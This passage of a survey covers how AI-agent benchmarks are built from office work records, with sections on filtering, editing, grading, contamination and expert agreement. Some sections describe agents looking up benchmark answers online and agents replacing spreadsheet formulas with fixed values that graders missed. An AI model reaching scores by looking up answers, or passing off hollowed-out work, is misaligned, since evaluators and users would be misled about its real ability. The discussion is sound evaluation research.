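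These two workbooks show that experienced researchers can misread a change even after a detailed comparison, but two workbooks from one department are too few to show how often outsiders do so. A larger study could ask annotators to write down the purpose of each change before the workbooks' creators explain it, then count how often the annotators were right. Companies might allow such a study even if, like Alliander, they wouldn't publish the files.

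### When the later version is wrong

The gas report also shows why the newer file isn't always a good reference output. Between versions 18 and 19, the share of formulas that changed fell from 32% to zero. The creator had added the new month's data but forgotten to adjust the formulas. To an annotator, this pair would look like a simple data-entry task. An agent that also updated the formulas would have done the job better than the reference output, but might fail for making unrequested changes.

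Dou and colleagues found that in 61 of VEnron's 360 families (16.9%), at least one version of a workbook had more Excel error values than the version before it. Hermans and Murphy-Hill counted individual Enron files instead, and found errors in 2,205 of the 9,120 with formulas (24%), or 14% of all 15,770 they analyzed.

Neither study measured how often a later version would make a bad reference output. VEnron's families average about 20 files each, and one bad version is enough to put a family among the 61, so the rate for a single pair of versions could be much lower. But 109 of the families contain no formulas and so couldn't have errors of this kind, and the 61 make up nearly a quarter of the 251 that do contain formulas. Some error values are also harmless. For example, a report that calculates monthly averages may show a division error for December until December's figures arrive.

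Both counts also leave out formulas that run normally but calculate the wrong thing. Hermans and Murphy-Hill point out that researchers can't identify these without knowing what the spreadsheet's author intended. In Enron's storage report, one column divides each monthly volume by the number of days in the month. When somebody updated the June file for July, one formula kept dividing by 30 instead of 31. The monthly volume in that row was zero, so the result was still correct and Excel showed no error value. The faulty formula stayed in the files through August, until somebody redesigned the report for September.

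### What expert repair can and can't fix

Before FINCH's experts accept a pair of versions, they can remove unrelated changes, correct errors and finish an update that the employee left incomplete. Other files in the family can help them. Xu and colleagues recommend checking versions against one another, and the September storage report, for example, shows how the July formula should have worked. Reviewers also check the workflows, and about 40% went through at least one round of revision.

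Repairs can introduce new errors because cells depend on one another. In the Enron files, an average of 9.6 other formulas depended on each cell with an error value, and Hermans and Murphy-Hill found one formula at the end of a chain of 1,205 cells. An expert who corrects one number may change totals on sheets that nobody has checked. If the expert corrects only the reference output, the instruction no longer accounts for every difference between the two files.

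An old error may appear in both versions of the spreadsheet. If the expert leaves it in, an agent that fixes it may fail for making an unrequested change. Correcting it in both files removes a difficulty that the employee faced. It might be better to leave the error in the input and tell graders to accept either a correction or a note pointing it out, as long as the agent also completes the requested work.

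Editing also makes it harder to tell whether the expert understood the original change. The expert writes an instruction to fit the files and then edits the files to fit the instruction, so the instruction and files will match even if the employee was doing something else. Small edits could turn any of the three explanations for the budget into a consistent task.

Benchmark makers could address this by publishing the original pair of files with the edited pair and a list of the expert's changes. Other researchers could then see how much of the reference output came from the employee and how much from the expert, and could compare agents' scores on lightly and heavily edited tasks. The Enron files are already public, so the main extra work would be removing personal details from the originals.

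## Deriving tasks from session logs and finished work

When office staff give a job to an AI agent, the software can log the whole session, including their messages, the files they upload, the tools the agent uses and the files it produces. These logs fill some of the gaps in the Enron archive. They keep each request together with its files, and the request is usually complete enough for an agent to act on, because staff can't rely on the agent having heard the details in a meeting or phone call.

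### From session to task in EnterpriseClawBench

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseClawBench* from agent sessions at an AI startup with more than 100 employees, using an automated pipeline to turn the sessions into tasks. Between March and May 2026, staff wrote to the agent in private or group chats, attached files and got finished files back.

An employee may ask for two unrelated things in the same chat session, or spread one request over several messages. The pipeline therefore first splits and merges the messages so that each candidate task covers a single job. This produced 5,291 candidates.

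Simple checks then remove candidates that nobody could reproduce. One check drops any candidate with fewer than ten characters of text from the user, such as a single question mark. Another checks that every file the employee attached can be found. In one session, an employee asked for an evaluation based on the transcript of a recording. The request was understandable, but the pipeline rejected the task because it couldn't find the transcript, and any agent would have failed without it.

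The logs also have web addresses and file paths blanked out for privacy. The pipeline restores an address if the surrounding text matches only one address on the same website in the raw session, or if the raw session contains only one public address from that website. Otherwise it rejects the candidate. It also rejects tasks that rely on a web page it can't reach.

The pipeline next checks whether the request makes sense by itself. One employee had told the agent only to "automatically deliver" something. The agent asked whether this meant writing an evaluation, setting up a delivery process or something else, and the pipeline rejected the candidate as ambiguous. The agent was right to ask, but a benchmark that gives each agent a single prompt can't reward clarifying questions.

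The pipeline rewrites each remaining exchange as a single prompt. In one example, an employee wanted help with a project's daily report. The employee promised to send a meeting transcript, some notes and progress updates from colleagues, and told the agent to wait until all three had arrived. The original text had 4,803 characters, including timestamps, account codes and system messages. The rewritten prompt has 1,859 characters and includes the file locations, the updates and the previous day's report as a template.

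The new prompt is much easier to read, but the agent no longer has to keep track of what has arrived. If an employee changed the request after seeing a draft, the single prompt has to either include the change from the start or leave it out. Either way, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can revise its work after feedback.

### Who decides what a good answer is

Unlike the files in an email thread between colleagues, the finished file in a session log comes from an AI agent. It may be wrong, so it makes a poor reference output. EnterpriseClawBench instead grades deliverables with fixed rules and a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), both of which the pipeline generates. The rules cover such things as whether the agent handed in the right type and number of files and whether they open, while the rubric covers the quality of the content.

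In one finance task, an employee attached two workbooks of revenue, costs, profits and cash flows, and asked the agent to "calibrate and analyze" them. One workbook had many error cells where the other had normal values. The rubric gives 30% of the marks for matching the source figures and justifying how the errors were handled. Other criteria require the agent to use both files, cover cash flow and give finance staff practical guidance on handling the anomalies.

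Most of these requirements follow from the request or the files, but the employee didn't ask for guidance on anomalies. They might have welcomed it or wanted only a clean table. No one can settle such questions with Enron's records. These sessions, however, were only months old, so Zhong and colleagues could have asked the employees to check the rubrics for their own requests, but they don't report doing so.

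The last step is a trial in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It confirms that the input files upload, an agent can run, and its deliverable downloads and reaches the right grader. After these steps, 852 tasks remained, or 16% of the candidates. The largest groups are from product management and engineering, with fewer from finance, marketing, sales, human resources and executives.

Zhong and colleagues manually audited 120 of their 852 tasks and used those 120 for their main comparison of agents. They don't explain how they chose the tasks, what the auditors checked or how many tasks failed the audit. GPT-5.5 scored 0.766 out of 1 on the full set with one harness, while the best of 32 combinations of model and harness scored 0.663 on the audited tasks. The audited tasks may be harder or have stricter criteria, so the audit doesn't show that the other 732 are equally sound.

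### From 1.6 million conversations to 107 tasks

RealReplicaBench comes from the team behind Accio, Alibaba.com's AI agent for online commerce. According to the columnist 数字生命卡兹克, in *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, the team organized about 1.6 million complete conversations into 200,000 workflows and condensed those into about 2,000 with high commercial value. It then kept 107 that it could reproduce and grade clearly.

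That is one task for every 15,000 conversations, whereas EnterpriseClawBench kept about one candidate in six. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because EnterpriseClawBench's count starts after its pipeline divided sessions into jobs. The middle of Accio's process is also somewhat unclear. 钛媒体's *Accio开源首个真实电商Agent基准测试* lists 200,000 "execution traces" alongside the conversations. These would be logs of an agent's actions rather than summaries of what users wanted.

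Accio's team also selected tasks for commercial value, which EnterpriseClawBench's pipeline didn't do. This makes sense for a company that wants to know whether agents can handle valuable jobs, but the selected tasks are less representative of what its customers usually ask for.

In one task, a purchasing manager called Dana returns from a few days away to about 300 emails. She has to choose a supplier for an aluminum laptop stand that day. The requirements are spread across ten emails and change along the way. The agent has to find the cheapest qualified supplier among 20, label the winning quote, flag three suspicious requests to change bank details, draft a reply and schedule a meeting. It also has to submit a summary in a set format.

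A program then inspects the mailbox, drafts, calendar and summary. It makes 42 checks in 23 groups, and a single error fails the task. 数字生命卡兹克 reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 65 of the 107 tasks.

Dana's mailbox also contains four sets of suppliers with confusingly similar names, which suggests that somebody designed it as a test. Another task takes place partly on a simulated freight-booking website. The benchmark's makers may therefore have taken the jobs and their typical difficulties from the customers' conversations and invented many of the details. Such tasks are simulated rather than derived from work records, but they are much easier to publish. Fortune (2026) describes the benchmark, now called CommerceAgentBench, as open source. Zhong and colleagues released their method but none of their data, because the sessions contain internal company information.

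### Asking staff about their work

Researchers can also ask people to describe their work. Workspace-Bench (May 2026) did this with a questionnaire at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Staff could explain what a task was for, which an annotator comparing two versions of a spreadsheet often has to guess.

Experts removed the trivial and vague answers and condensed the rest into the benchmark's 154 scenarios. One scenario involves scoring customers and recommending products based on client profiles, purchase histories and records of past contact. Tang and colleagues then had 25 annotators write the tasks, about 2.5 per scenario on average. The tasks are set in the simulated workspaces of five employees.

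The instructions are deliberately incomplete, and the agent has to find the missing information in the workspace. This is fairer than giving an agent an incomplete Enron email, because the annotators know that the workspace contains what is missing.

For every task, an annotator draws a dependency graph showing which files an agent must use and how they depend on one another. The average task has 4.7 files and 5.1 links between them. An AI grader identifies the files the agent used from the log and compares them with the graph.

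Suppose a sales report requires three files: the orders, the returns and the final price list. The agent uses the orders and returns, but also an old price list and an irrelevant meeting note. Two of its four files are correct, so its precision is 2/4, or 0.50. It found two of the three necessary files, so its recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The benchmark combines the two in a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57

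The grader scores the links in the same way, which can expose an agent that wrote a convincing report from obsolete prices. But the same information often exists in several places. If the final prices were also in an email, an agent that took them from there would lose points for a valid choice, unless the annotator had allowed for it.

The graph is separate from the rubric, which averages 19.1 criteria per task. About 55% of the criteria concern the result, 25% concern basic requirements such as the file's name and format, and 20% concern the way the agent worked. An AI pipeline makes vague criteria more specific, for example by replacing "Is the calculation correct?" with a check for a particular number. Human experts then review the criteria, graphs and reference outputs.

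*WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 tasks from the public Workspace-Bench into 1,151 shorter questions. Some ask which files a job depends on, and their reference answers come from Workspace-Bench's dependency graphs. If an annotator left a necessary file out of a graph, the reference answers based on it would omit that file too.

### Working backwards from a finished file

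For FINCH's third route, Dong and colleagues had experts start from a finished spreadsheet or report, write a realistic instruction for it, and create the input file and reference output. An investment firm's valuation model could become a financial modeling task, and a World Bank report could become a task of summarizing data and drawing charts.

The expert's choice of what to remove largely determines the difficulty. Suppose a finished model values a small business by its cash flow over three years. The cash flow is $100,000 in the first year and grows by 5% a year. The model discounts each year's amount at 8% a year because money received later is worth less today:

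Value = 100,000/1.08 + 105,000/1.08² + 110,250/1.08³ ≈ $270,000

If the expert removes only the final value, the agent has to apply a standard formula. If the expert also removes the forecast, the agent has to build it from the growth rate. Removing the discount rate makes the task harder still, but it also means there is no single correct answer. An agent that chose 9% would get about $265,000, and a mismatch with the original model would not be enough reason for a grader to fail it.

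The reconstructed input is probably tidier than the original, as it is when an email thread has only the finished workbook. The analyst may have had to choose between several conflicting forecasts, but the finished model contains only the chosen one. If the source is a published report, an agent with web access might also find the answer online.

The Canadian government's bilingual reports need less reconstruction because both language versions already exist. An expert can use one as the input and the other as the reference output. But only three FINCH workflows involve translation.

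### Paid freelance projects

A freelance project can provide a more complete record, because the client has to tell the freelancer what to make. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, an AI data company, made from such projects. It has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Each project has a client's brief, input files and a professional's finished work, which serves as the reference output.

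The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and are worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, but much longer projects raised the average to 28.9 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects for which human graders think a reasonable client would accept its work.

These projects resemble FINCH's strongly grounded email threads because the request, inputs and result all survive. The brief is probably clearer than a typical Enron email because the client was often writing to a stranger. It may still leave out decisions that the client and freelancer made during the work. The projects also include a lot of design and media work, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent can handle accounts.

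When the Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort.

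Better models account for only part of the rise to 16.1%. The harness in the July evaluation had a second agent inspect each deliverable as a demanding client would and send it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

### What survives and what can be shared

| Source | Who stated the goal | Original inputs | Who wrote the reference output | Can the data be released? |
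|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session logs: EnterpriseClawBench | An employee, in a chat that the pipeline rewrote | Survive; the pipeline rejects tasks with missing files | No reference output; the pipeline wrote rules and a rubric | No, they contain internal information |
| Session logs: RealReplicaBench | Accio's users, then the benchmark's makers | Unclear; some settings are simulated | The makers, as checks on the final result | Yes, the 107 tasks are open source |
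| Reported workflows: Workspace-Bench | Staff, in a questionnaire; annotators wrote the instructions | Not used | Annotators | Yes, the workspaces are simulated |
| Finished work: FINCH's third route | An expert, afterwards | Often missing; an expert constructs them | The original author, with an expert's changes | Yes, if the source files are public |
| Finished work: Remote Labor Index | A client, in a brief | Survive | A freelancer | Only with permission from those who hold the rights |

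Permission is easier to get for a freelance project than for a session log, because a project usually has one client and one freelancer, while a log can contain messages from people who never used the agent. In the daily report example from EnterpriseClawBench, one quoted message tags colleagues eight times. Removing the names wouldn't be enough, because the progress updates describe unreleased products.

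A company that can't publish its logs could have outside reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement and compare a random sample of sessions with the tasks made from them. The reviewers could publish how often the rewritten prompt changed the request and how often the rubric required something the employee hadn't asked for. They could also examine a sample of the rejected sessions to see what kinds of work the pipeline leaves out.

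## What a score on derived tasks says about real work

People who build a benchmark from work records usually want its score to indicate how well an agent would do the work itself. The argument for reading it that way has four premises:

1. The tasks come from real work.
2. The selected tasks resemble the rest of that work.
3. Editing keeps what made the tasks hard.
4. The agent has not seen the answers.

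If all of these assumptions hold, an agent that passes 40% of the tasks should complete about 40% of similar jobs in an office. If one fails, the score may still show which of two agents is better, but it is no longer a reliable estimate of the share of office jobs an agent would complete.

### How much of a task is real

Dong and colleagues argue that researchers should observe professional work where it happens before they define it. FINCH's email workflows fit this approach better than those whose requests were written afterwards by an expert.

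Benchmark makers use the word "real" loosely. In a table comparing benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues count Workspace-Bench as "real-source", meaning that its underlying sources come from real use. ByteDance staff described real jobs, but the benchmark's folders contain public documents and AI-written emails. Readers learn more by asking separately whether the request, the files and the reference output come from real work.

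*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) presents a benchmark of 70 spreadsheet questions from the AI data company Surge AI. Professionals in 13 fields, from construction to health care, wrote each question as they would put it to a colleague. They prepared the files from public data or modeled them on files they use at work. People who do such jobs therefore chose and wrote the tasks, rather than deriving them from work records.

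### What the filters remove

Benchmark makers usually keep only records with complete files, a self-contained request and a result somebody can grade. Each condition is reasonable but removes a particular kind of work.

Requiring complete files removes jobs in which somebody first has to get something from a colleague. EnterpriseClawBench's pipeline rejected one session in which the employee, apparently wanting a competitor analysis, had sent little more than a link to an article that the pipeline couldn't open. A human assistant would have asked for a copy. Requiring a self-contained request removes jobs that rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which customers count as small. Requiring a gradable result removes a lot of advice, negotiation and planning, because nobody can write down in advance what a good outcome would be.

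Zhong and colleagues argue that without the check for missing files, the score would mix up unavailable data with lack of ability. That is a good reason for the check when comparing agents. But an employer wants to know how often an agent will finish the job, and a missing file is one reason it may not.

Suppose that an office gives an agent 1,000 requests, and that a benchmark's filters keep most of the clear ones and few of the others:

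| Kind of request | All requests | Passed | Kept for the benchmark | Passed among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with complete files | 500 | 350 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Needs a file or an answer from a colleague | 300 | 90 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Relies on an unwritten rule | 200 | 40 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 450 | 293 (65%) |

The agent's pass rate on each kind of request is the same in the office and in the benchmark. Its overall pass rate is higher in the benchmark (65%) than in the office (48%) only because clear requests make up 89% of the benchmark but half of the office's work.

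Filters can also lower a score. Suppose the same office sends 500 more requests, all trivial, such as saving a workbook as a PDF. The agent passes 475 of them, but the benchmark's makers drop them as too easy. The agent's real pass rate is then 955 out of 1,500, or 64%, and the benchmark's 65% is close to it only by chance. Without a sample of the rejected requests, nobody can tell whether a benchmark's score is too high or too low.

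EnterpriseClawBench illustrates how much task selection can affect scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run with a harness called DeepAgents, scored 0.749 out of 1 on all 852 tasks, but only 0.62 to 0.64 on the 120 that Zhong and colleagues had audited. The model and harness were the same, so the choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. The four models that ran on the full set kept broadly the same order on the smaller one, which suggests that selection affects the level of the scores more than the ranking.

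There is also some evidence that unwritten knowledge makes work harder. Agents scored lower on marketing and finance tasks than on most others, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that company-specific conventions are part of the reason. These tasks had all passed the check for self-contained requests, so requests that depended on unexplained conventions would probably have been harder still.

FINCH's annotators also skipped workflows that resembled earlier ones. This gives the benchmark more variety, but a report that staff update every month counts no more than a model somebody built once. FINCH's score is therefore closer to an average over kinds of work than over everything an office does in a year.

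### Choosing tasks that models have failed

GDP.xlsx deliberately selects for difficulty. Each task author started from a workflow in which frontier models, the most capable available, had failed them. The agent gets a request and one workbook or data file, and its written answer passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. On the leaderboard of 30 September 2026, which covers 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%.

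The best agent's failure rate of three-fifths applies to the benchmark's tasks, not to all spreadsheet questions. Suppose a professional asks a model 1,000 questions and it gets 100 wrong. That model would score zero on a benchmark made from those 100. If a newer model answers 40 of them correctly, along with the other 900, it scores 40% on the benchmark and 94% on all the professional's questions. For GDP.xlsx, the equivalent of the 94% is unknown, because its makers don't report how many other workflows the models had handled well.

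Strict grading lowers the scores too. One request was for the codes in a clinical data dictionary that identify patients who hadn't left their homes for over four weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra listed only three of the eight codes, so it failed. This is severe, but a reader who assumed the list was complete would have missed patients.

Hard tasks can separate models that would look alike on easy ones. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a test that both passed 95% of the time would have hidden the improvement. However, selecting tasks for difficulty can also affect the ranking. If most of the failures used to select them came from one company's models, the tasks may also be unusually hard for that company's newer models.

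### Enron's records and today's offices

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the Enron data mostly reflects how people worked in the early 2000s, and that office software and collaboration have changed since. But they argue that email and spreadsheets were already fairly mature then and are still central to finance work.

*Enron versus EUSES* partly supports them. Fewer than 0.1% of the Enron formulas used a function that Microsoft had replaced by 2015, so an old workbook still makes sense in a newer version of Excel. But an old workbook can't test functions that Microsoft added later or show what happens when several people edit the same file online.

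Enron may also be unusual for its time. The Enron and EUSES spreadsheets are similar in size and complexity, but their lists of the fifteen most used functions have only six in common. The choice of functions may depend on the company, the department or the field, so an energy trader's workbooks could differ from a hospital's or a retailer's regardless of when they were made.

FINCH adds newer material to reduce the problem, including World Bank reports and Canadian public accounts from 2024, Adidas's 2024 financial statement, and tasks that use data from current finance software. Some tasks require web searches for information up to April 2025.

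Much of this newer material is finished, published documents, which come without the email that requested the work and usually without an earlier draft. FINCH's best evidence of what people ask for is therefore about 25 years old, and experts had to imagine many of the requests for its recent documents. EnterpriseClawBench has real requests from 2026, but they all come from one AI startup, and Zhong and colleagues warn that the results may not represent other organizations.

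### What survives editing

Rewriting a request can remove the decision that made the job hard, as it did with Karen's "usual" treatment of small customers. Benchmark makers can reply that much of the difficulty is in the files, and FINCH's analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures supports this. Mistakes about formulas, such as not working out the business rule behind one, were the main cause of 35% of the failures. Another 25% came from selecting the wrong data, and 25% from faulty code.

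The edited workbooks are clearly still difficult. But this analysis can't show how much difficulty the editing removed, because the agents never worked from the original requests.

GDP.xlsx shows that a benchmark can omit some information from its requests and still have gradable answers. Of its 70 requests, 58 don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet", and most don't specify where the agent should look. In 14 tasks, the request contains a wrong figure or can't be answered from the file, and the agent has to point this out.

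In another task, two products looked equally ready on a workbook's main status sheet. A pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it, and a separate tab showed that party handling it for one product. GPT-6 Astra recommended both products and wrote that the workbook didn't identify who was handling the certification. Graders can fairly fail that answer because the information was in the file, but they couldn't use the same method to test a rule that only a colleague knew.

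### Whether the agent has seen the answers

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify the ways in which information about an answer can reach a model without the model doing the task. Three of them matter for FINCH:

| Route | What it would mean for FINCH | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items in the training data | A model trains on FINCH's instructions and reference outputs | Keep the items private |
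| Source documents in the training data | A model trains on Enron's files or a World Bank report | Use sources that were never public |
| Answers found during the run | An agent finds a reference output on the web | Block web access and read the logs |

Keeping a benchmark private prevents only the first of these. Even if FINCH had never been published, developers could still have trained models on the Enron archive.

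Some language models have certainly been trained on Enron emails. *The Pile* (2021) describes a public collection of text, including Enron emails, for training language models. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Jurassic-1 among the models trained on it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on the Pile for email addresses and phone numbers that appear in both the Enron archive and the Pile, and found that larger models reproduced more of them.

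Those models are old, but newer ones have also been tested. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked three models for the Enron email addresses of 200 people, excluding addresses that a model could guess from the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 15.5% of the addresses, a large Qwen model 5%, and a small one 0.5%. No model produced any of the addresses the researchers had made up for 100 fictional employees, so the correct answers were very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

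Training on the source emails doesn't necessarily give a model the answers, though. The Pile contains text derived from the emails, and the Carnegie Mellon copy that Zhang and Mireshghallah used has no attachments. A model trained on either could learn who worked with whom, or what the "RAC rankings" were, even if its training data included no corrected workbook. An Enron employee would have known such things too. According to Angulo and colleagues, earlier access becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

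Enron's spreadsheets are also public. *SpreadsheetCoder* (2021) tested a formula-predicting system on more than 17,000 Enron workbooks from a public GitHub page. This doesn't show that any current model was trained on them. Even if one was, recalling thousands of corrected cells should be much harder than recalling an email address.

However, a model may still store information that it fails to recall. When Zhang and Mireshghallah further trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on unrelated factual questions that contained no email addresses, its recall rose from 15.5% to 37%.

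Benchmark makers could use their own edits to check whether an agent is recalling the original records. If an annotator had replaced a figure throughout the input and reference files, and an agent's deliverable contained the original Enron figure, the agent must have got it from somewhere other than those files.

### Reference files on the open web

Agents with web access may be able to look up a benchmark's answers instead of remembering them. Dong and colleagues let ChatGPT and Claude browse the web during FINCH's tests, although they label only 11 of the 172 workflows as involving web search. They have also put reference outputs on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where anyone can download them. One reference workbook dates from early 2026, after the first results came out, and carries the upload note "upload labels for the remaining 100 workflows". Agents tested since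 then may be able to find answers that weren't online when the first agents were tested, which would make their scores hard to compare.

Nobody has reported how often agents look up FINCH's answers, but there are figures for medical questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a web-searching agent from Alibaba on six public benchmarks and found leaked benchmark material in its searches for all six. They estimate that this raised scores by up to 4%. The agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, the worst affected benchmark.

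The MedMCQA results also show why finding a question should be treated separately from finding its answer. The agent got 97.5% right on the 324 questions where it found a page with the answer, but only 61.7% on the 115 where it found the question's wording or context without the answer. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, but finding the question didn't guarantee a correct answer.

An agent is probably less likely to find FINCH's answers by accident than the answers to medical exam questions, which many websites copy. A FINCH answer is often a workbook in a dataset that the agent would have to find and open. But an agent that recognized the benchmark could go straight to that dataset.

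GDP.xlsx keeps agents from finding answers online by blocking web access and keeping 67 of its 70 tasks private. FINCH can't block the web for every task, because some of its workflows need current information. It could block browsing for the others, but agents would then lose a tool that office workers normally have. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's makers can't guarantee in advance that an agent won't find the answers, since this depends on the particular run. Whoever reports a score therefore has to check the logs of the runs that produced it.

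### From a score to one office's work

Dong and colleagues describe FINCH mainly as a tool for evaluation and diagnosis, which is a more modest claim than the full argument would require. They warn that results on benchmarks like it should not lead people to rely too heavily on agents. For diagnosis, the breakdown of a score is more useful than the total.

In FINCH's human grading, GPT-5.1 Pro, an OpenAI model from late 2025, passed 38.4% of the workflows overall. It passed 48.6% of those with one task, 42.4% with two, 33.3% with three and 5.6% with four or more. If 70% of an office's jobs had one task, 20% had two and 10% had three, and the jobs were otherwise like FINCH's, the model's expected pass rate would be about 46% (0.7 × 48.6 + 0.2 × 42.4 + 0.1 × 33.3).

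Changing the number of tasks probably wouldn't make a benchmark score a reliable forecast of real office work, since the two differ in many other ways. An office that wanted a reliable forecast would do better to grade the agent on a random sample of its own requests, including vague ones and those with missing files.

### Privacy and outside checking

Outsiders can test most of these premises only if they can see the data, but work records contain information about people who may not want outsiders to see it. SheetJS notes that the original Enron collection included birth dates and social security numbers, and a full copy is still online.

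FINCH's annotators deleted contact details and signatures. They also avoided workflows that depended on sensitive personal attributes, which may exclude ordinary office work such as payroll. These steps keep the benchmark from spreading some personal details further, but they can't remove the originals from the web or from models that have memorized them.

FINCH uses Enron's emails under open licenses from the people who distribute them. Those licenses make reuse legally easier, but they aren't consent from the employees. Zhang and Mireshghallah therefore treat the addresses as sensitive, and they kept their own list private.

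Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, released none of EnterpriseClawBench's data. This protects the startup's staff and customers and helps keep the tasks out of training data. But outsiders can't test a new agent on the tasks, check the rubrics or see whether the filters rejected the hardest requests. The published examples, with names and amounts masked, show how the method works, but they may not be representative because Zhong and colleagues chose them.

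GDP.xlsx publishes part of its benchmark, namely three tasks and the software that runs the agents. This was easier than publishing real sessions would be, because the files could be prepared with publication in mind. A company that wanted to publish even three real sessions might need permission from everyone mentioned in them.

A company that records its staff's sessions with an agent could ask for their permission beforehand, which nobody could have done at Enron. But staff who knew that strangers might read their requests would probably write them more carefully and keep sensitive jobs away from the agent, so the records would be less typical of their work.

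## Expert annotation and how to measure agreement

Even if a benchmark's tasks represent real work well, its scores depend on the people who write the tasks and grade the deliverables. If two qualified accountants would grade the same workbook differently, an agent's score depends partly on which one grades it. Before benchmark makers can measure how often experts agree, they have to decide what the experts should agree on.

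### Three kinds of agreement

Experts can agree that a task is clear and realistic, that its reference output is right, or that a particular deliverable should pass. Agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others.

Suppose an instruction reads: "Add this year's depreciation for the delivery van to the asset schedule." Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years in which a company uses it. The company bought the van for $30,000 halfway through the year and expects it to last five years and then be worth nothing. Two accountants find the task clear and realistic but write different reference outputs. One writes $3,000, for six months of use, and the other writes $6,000, because some companies charge a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. Both would still fail a deliverable if the agent had entered the whole $30,000 as this year's cost.

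The two accountants can still disagree about the grade when they agree about the task and the answer. Suppose the instruction also says to count only the months since the purchase, so both accept $3,000. An agent types 3,000 into a column where every other row has a formula. One accountant passes the work because the figure is correct. The other fails it because the figure won't change if somebody later corrects the price of the van.

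*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, shows a similar pattern. It contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. For the public subset of 220 tasks, experts rated the instructions as well specified 89% of the time, underspecified 8% and overspecified 3%. Yet when two experts judged the same deliverable, their average agreement was only 71%, on a scale where random choices would score at least 50%.

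### How FINCH's team checked its workflows

Five experts wrote and reviewed FINCH's 172 workflows. All five have backgrounds in computer science, and two also have backgrounds in finance. Three have more than nine years of industry experience, and two are PhD or master's students.

One person proposed each workflow and usually two others reviewed it. Four of the five annotators mainly wrote workflows and reviewed part-time, while the fifth only reviewed, and checked every workflow. About 40% of the workflows went through at least one round of revision, and more than 20 workflows went through three or more. The team held regular discussions to settle difficult cases and keep its standards consistent. For the ten workflows adapted from WideSearch, it kept the existing annotations without revising them.

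Having one person check everything makes the standards more consistent, but that person's mistakes can affect the whole benchmark. Dong and colleagues don't say which of the five had this role. Unless it was one of the two with a finance background, some workflows may have had no reader with that background.

The team also used ChatGPT 5.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag possible problems, and people verified each one. People later graded deliverables from these same two products. If a flag led the team to move a reference output closer to a model's own answer, that model could gain an advantage. Human checking should catch flags that are plainly wrong, but it helps less when two answers are both defensible, as with the van.

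### What discussion until consensus can show

Discussion is a good way to improve a task because a reviewer may spot a missing file or an ambiguous instruction, which the author can then fix. The 40% revision rate suggests that FINCH's reviewers did more than approve the tasks.

But that rate doesn't measure disagreement, since a revision could correct a spelling mistake or replace the entire answer. The final consensus also doesn't show how often the experts would have agreed without talking to one another, because a team that discusses each case until nobody objects reaches 100% agreement however far apart its first opinions were. A reviewer who sees a proposed answer of $3,000 may accept it without considering $6,000, and others may defer to a team member who is more senior or more persuasive.

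The team's members also learn one another's standards, which makes their later decisions more consistent. But a different group of accountants might settle on different standards. Testing this would require giving the tasks to experts who had not taken part in the discussions.

### How people graded FINCH's deliverables

People graded two agents' deliverables on all 172 workflows, 344 in total. GPT-5.1 Pro passed 66 workflows and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43. Dong and colleagues treat these human grades as the gold standard, but they don't say how many people graded each deliverable. They report agreement between people and a model judge, but no agreement coefficient between people.

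They also don't say whether the same person graded both agents' work on a given workflow. This could matter because the agents were only 23 passes apart. If a lenient grader handled more of one agent's deliverables and a strict grader more of the other's, part of that gap would come from differences between the graders.

Graders gave only a pass or a fail, to reduce subjectivity. This makes the grades easier to count, but it can turn a small difference of opinion into a large one. Two graders who would give a workbook 5 and 6 out of 10 hardly disagree, but if both set the pass mark between those scores, one will fail the workbook and the other will pass it.

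Agreement wouldn't prove that the grades were correct, either. Dong and colleagues found cases in which an agent had replaced formulas with fixed values and the human graders had missed it. The sheet looks the same on screen, so a second grader who inspected it in the same way would probably miss the change too and agree with the first grader's incorrect grade.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

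Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same grade. Suppose that two people independently grade 100 deliverables:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
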